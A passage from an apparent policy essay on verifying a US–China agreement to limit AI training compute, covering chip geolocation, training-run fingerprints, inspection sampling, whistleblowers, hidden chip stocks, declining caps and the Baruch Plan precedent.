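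| Checking computations | What a chip was used for | Needs years of research |
| Protecting whistleblowers | What staff know about cheating | Some national laws, but no international scheme |

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The New START treaty provides a precedent, as it allowed American and Russian inspectors to visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Data centres would be more awkward to open to inspectors, because most belong to companies and hold customers' data.

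New chips are the easiest to count because few companies make them or their memory. China would also have to let inspectors into SMIC. Power meters can then show whether a declared site is idle or in heavy use, but they reveal little about what it is being used for, and an operator could disguise a training run by adding useless computation.

### Where the chips are

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. It measures how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Customers can choose whether to install the software, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

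The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem closer. The check requires a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip. Otherwise, a different computer in Johor could respond in its place.

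Optional software does little to stop smugglers, who would not install it. A treaty would need a version that the owner could not remove, on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. China would be suspicious of it, because it has already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20. The United States and China would at least have to run the servers jointly.

### What the chips computed

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a few of the logged steps to see whether they led to the recorded weights. Fingerprints that matched no declared run would reveal undeclared training.

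Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly uses a share *f* of its chips and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one of the misused chips is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer misuses 1% of the chips at a site, inspectors who check a sample of 300 have a 95% chance of catching it, whether the site has 30,000 chips or three million. If it misuses only 0.1%, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

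The record is hard to make trustworthy because the state under inspection owns the chip and can take it apart. Existing chips have some features that protect data from other users, but nobody has shown that these would withstand an attack by a leading intelligence agency. The inspectors also have to repeat the training steps without learning the developer's methods. They might do this on machines at a neutral site that both governments have examined.

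### Who would talk

A secret project needs staff, any of whom could report it. Suppose 200 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

Whistleblowers would be a better check on the United States than on China, because China's intelligence law obliges citizens to help the state. California law already protects some AI employees who report dangers. An agreement could offer asylum to people who reveal cheating, but the Chinese government might see that as encouraging its citizens to defect. It would be reasonable to ask Chinese negotiators to accept more inspections in exchange, and American negotiators would have to expect more scrutiny of private companies than they are used to.

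### How good the checks must be

The checks do not have to be perfect. In the earlier invented trust dilemma, a state facing a 50% risk of catastrophe would hold back if it was at least 69% sure of its rival's restraint. Suppose inspections never raise false alarms, and the state initially thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. A clean inspection would then make it sure enough to hold back if inspections catch at least 55% of cheating. A state that had to be 90% sure, as in Katzke and Futerman's less encouraging example, would need inspections that catch 89%.

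Those figures make a modest agreement look achievable. But they count all cheating, including at places that inspectors do not know about.

### Hidden chips

Sampling and fingerprints work only on declared chips. An inventory that found 99% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total would miss 171,000, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using 32,500 chips. The uncertainty today is far greater than 1%, since Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents.

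A hidden site with 32,500 H100s would draw about 36 megawatts and need a cooling plant, which might be visible in satellite images. Its owner could split it into ten sites of under four megawatts, each about the size of an ordinary commercial data centre, though training would be slower because the chips would be farther apart. Intelligence agencies would then have to rely on purchase records, intercepted messages and informers.

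Chips fail, so a hidden stock shrinks over time if its owner cannot replace them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half the stock would be gone in under seven years. An agreement that counted every new chip from now on would therefore slowly make uncertainty about existing stocks less important, provided that the surviving chips did not become more useful.

### A cap that loosens every year

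Models trained under a fixed compute cap would probably still become more useful, because training methods keep getting more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it recently has, a training run capped at *C* operations would, after *t* years, match a run of *C* × 3ᵗ operations with today's methods. To keep models from getting better, the parties would have to lower the cap to *C* ÷ 3ᵗ.

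For a cap of 10²⁶ operations, this gives:

| Years from now | What a run at the fixed cap is worth today | Cap that would hold ability steady | H100s needed to reach that lower cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,800 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | Fewer than 1 |

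A fixed cap would permit the equivalent of a run nine times as large after two years and 243 times as large after five. Lowering the cap over time to offset this would make cheating much easier to hide. After five years, inspectors would be looking for about 130 chips, which fit in 17 standard servers. Each year, the hidden stock described above would lose a tenth of its chips but become 2.7 times as powerful overall.

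The calculation is too pessimistic if the cap slows the search for better methods. One study found that efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that pace, reaching the lowered cap after five years would take nearly 4,300 H100s, which inspectors would be much more likely to find. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could match a model from today's 10²⁶ FLOP run after about four years if efficiency tripled annually, but would need about eleven years if it grew 1.5-fold.

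This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. A ban on research would be the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small machine. It would also give governments a reason to watch scientists, many of them doing harmless work. A cap without such a ban could still gain several years, which would suit Greenblatt's Plan A better than it would suit an indefinite halt.

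### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put a decisive technology under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

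The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weakness as Baruch's, because the leader would keep its advantage until everyone else had submitted to the rules. An agreement today could avoid this more easily, because the United States and China both already have advanced models and large numbers of chips. They could open sites or lower caps in matching steps, and neither would have to give up a monopoly. But compute is a less stable thing to control than uranium, because the amount needed to reach a given AI capability shrinks by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.
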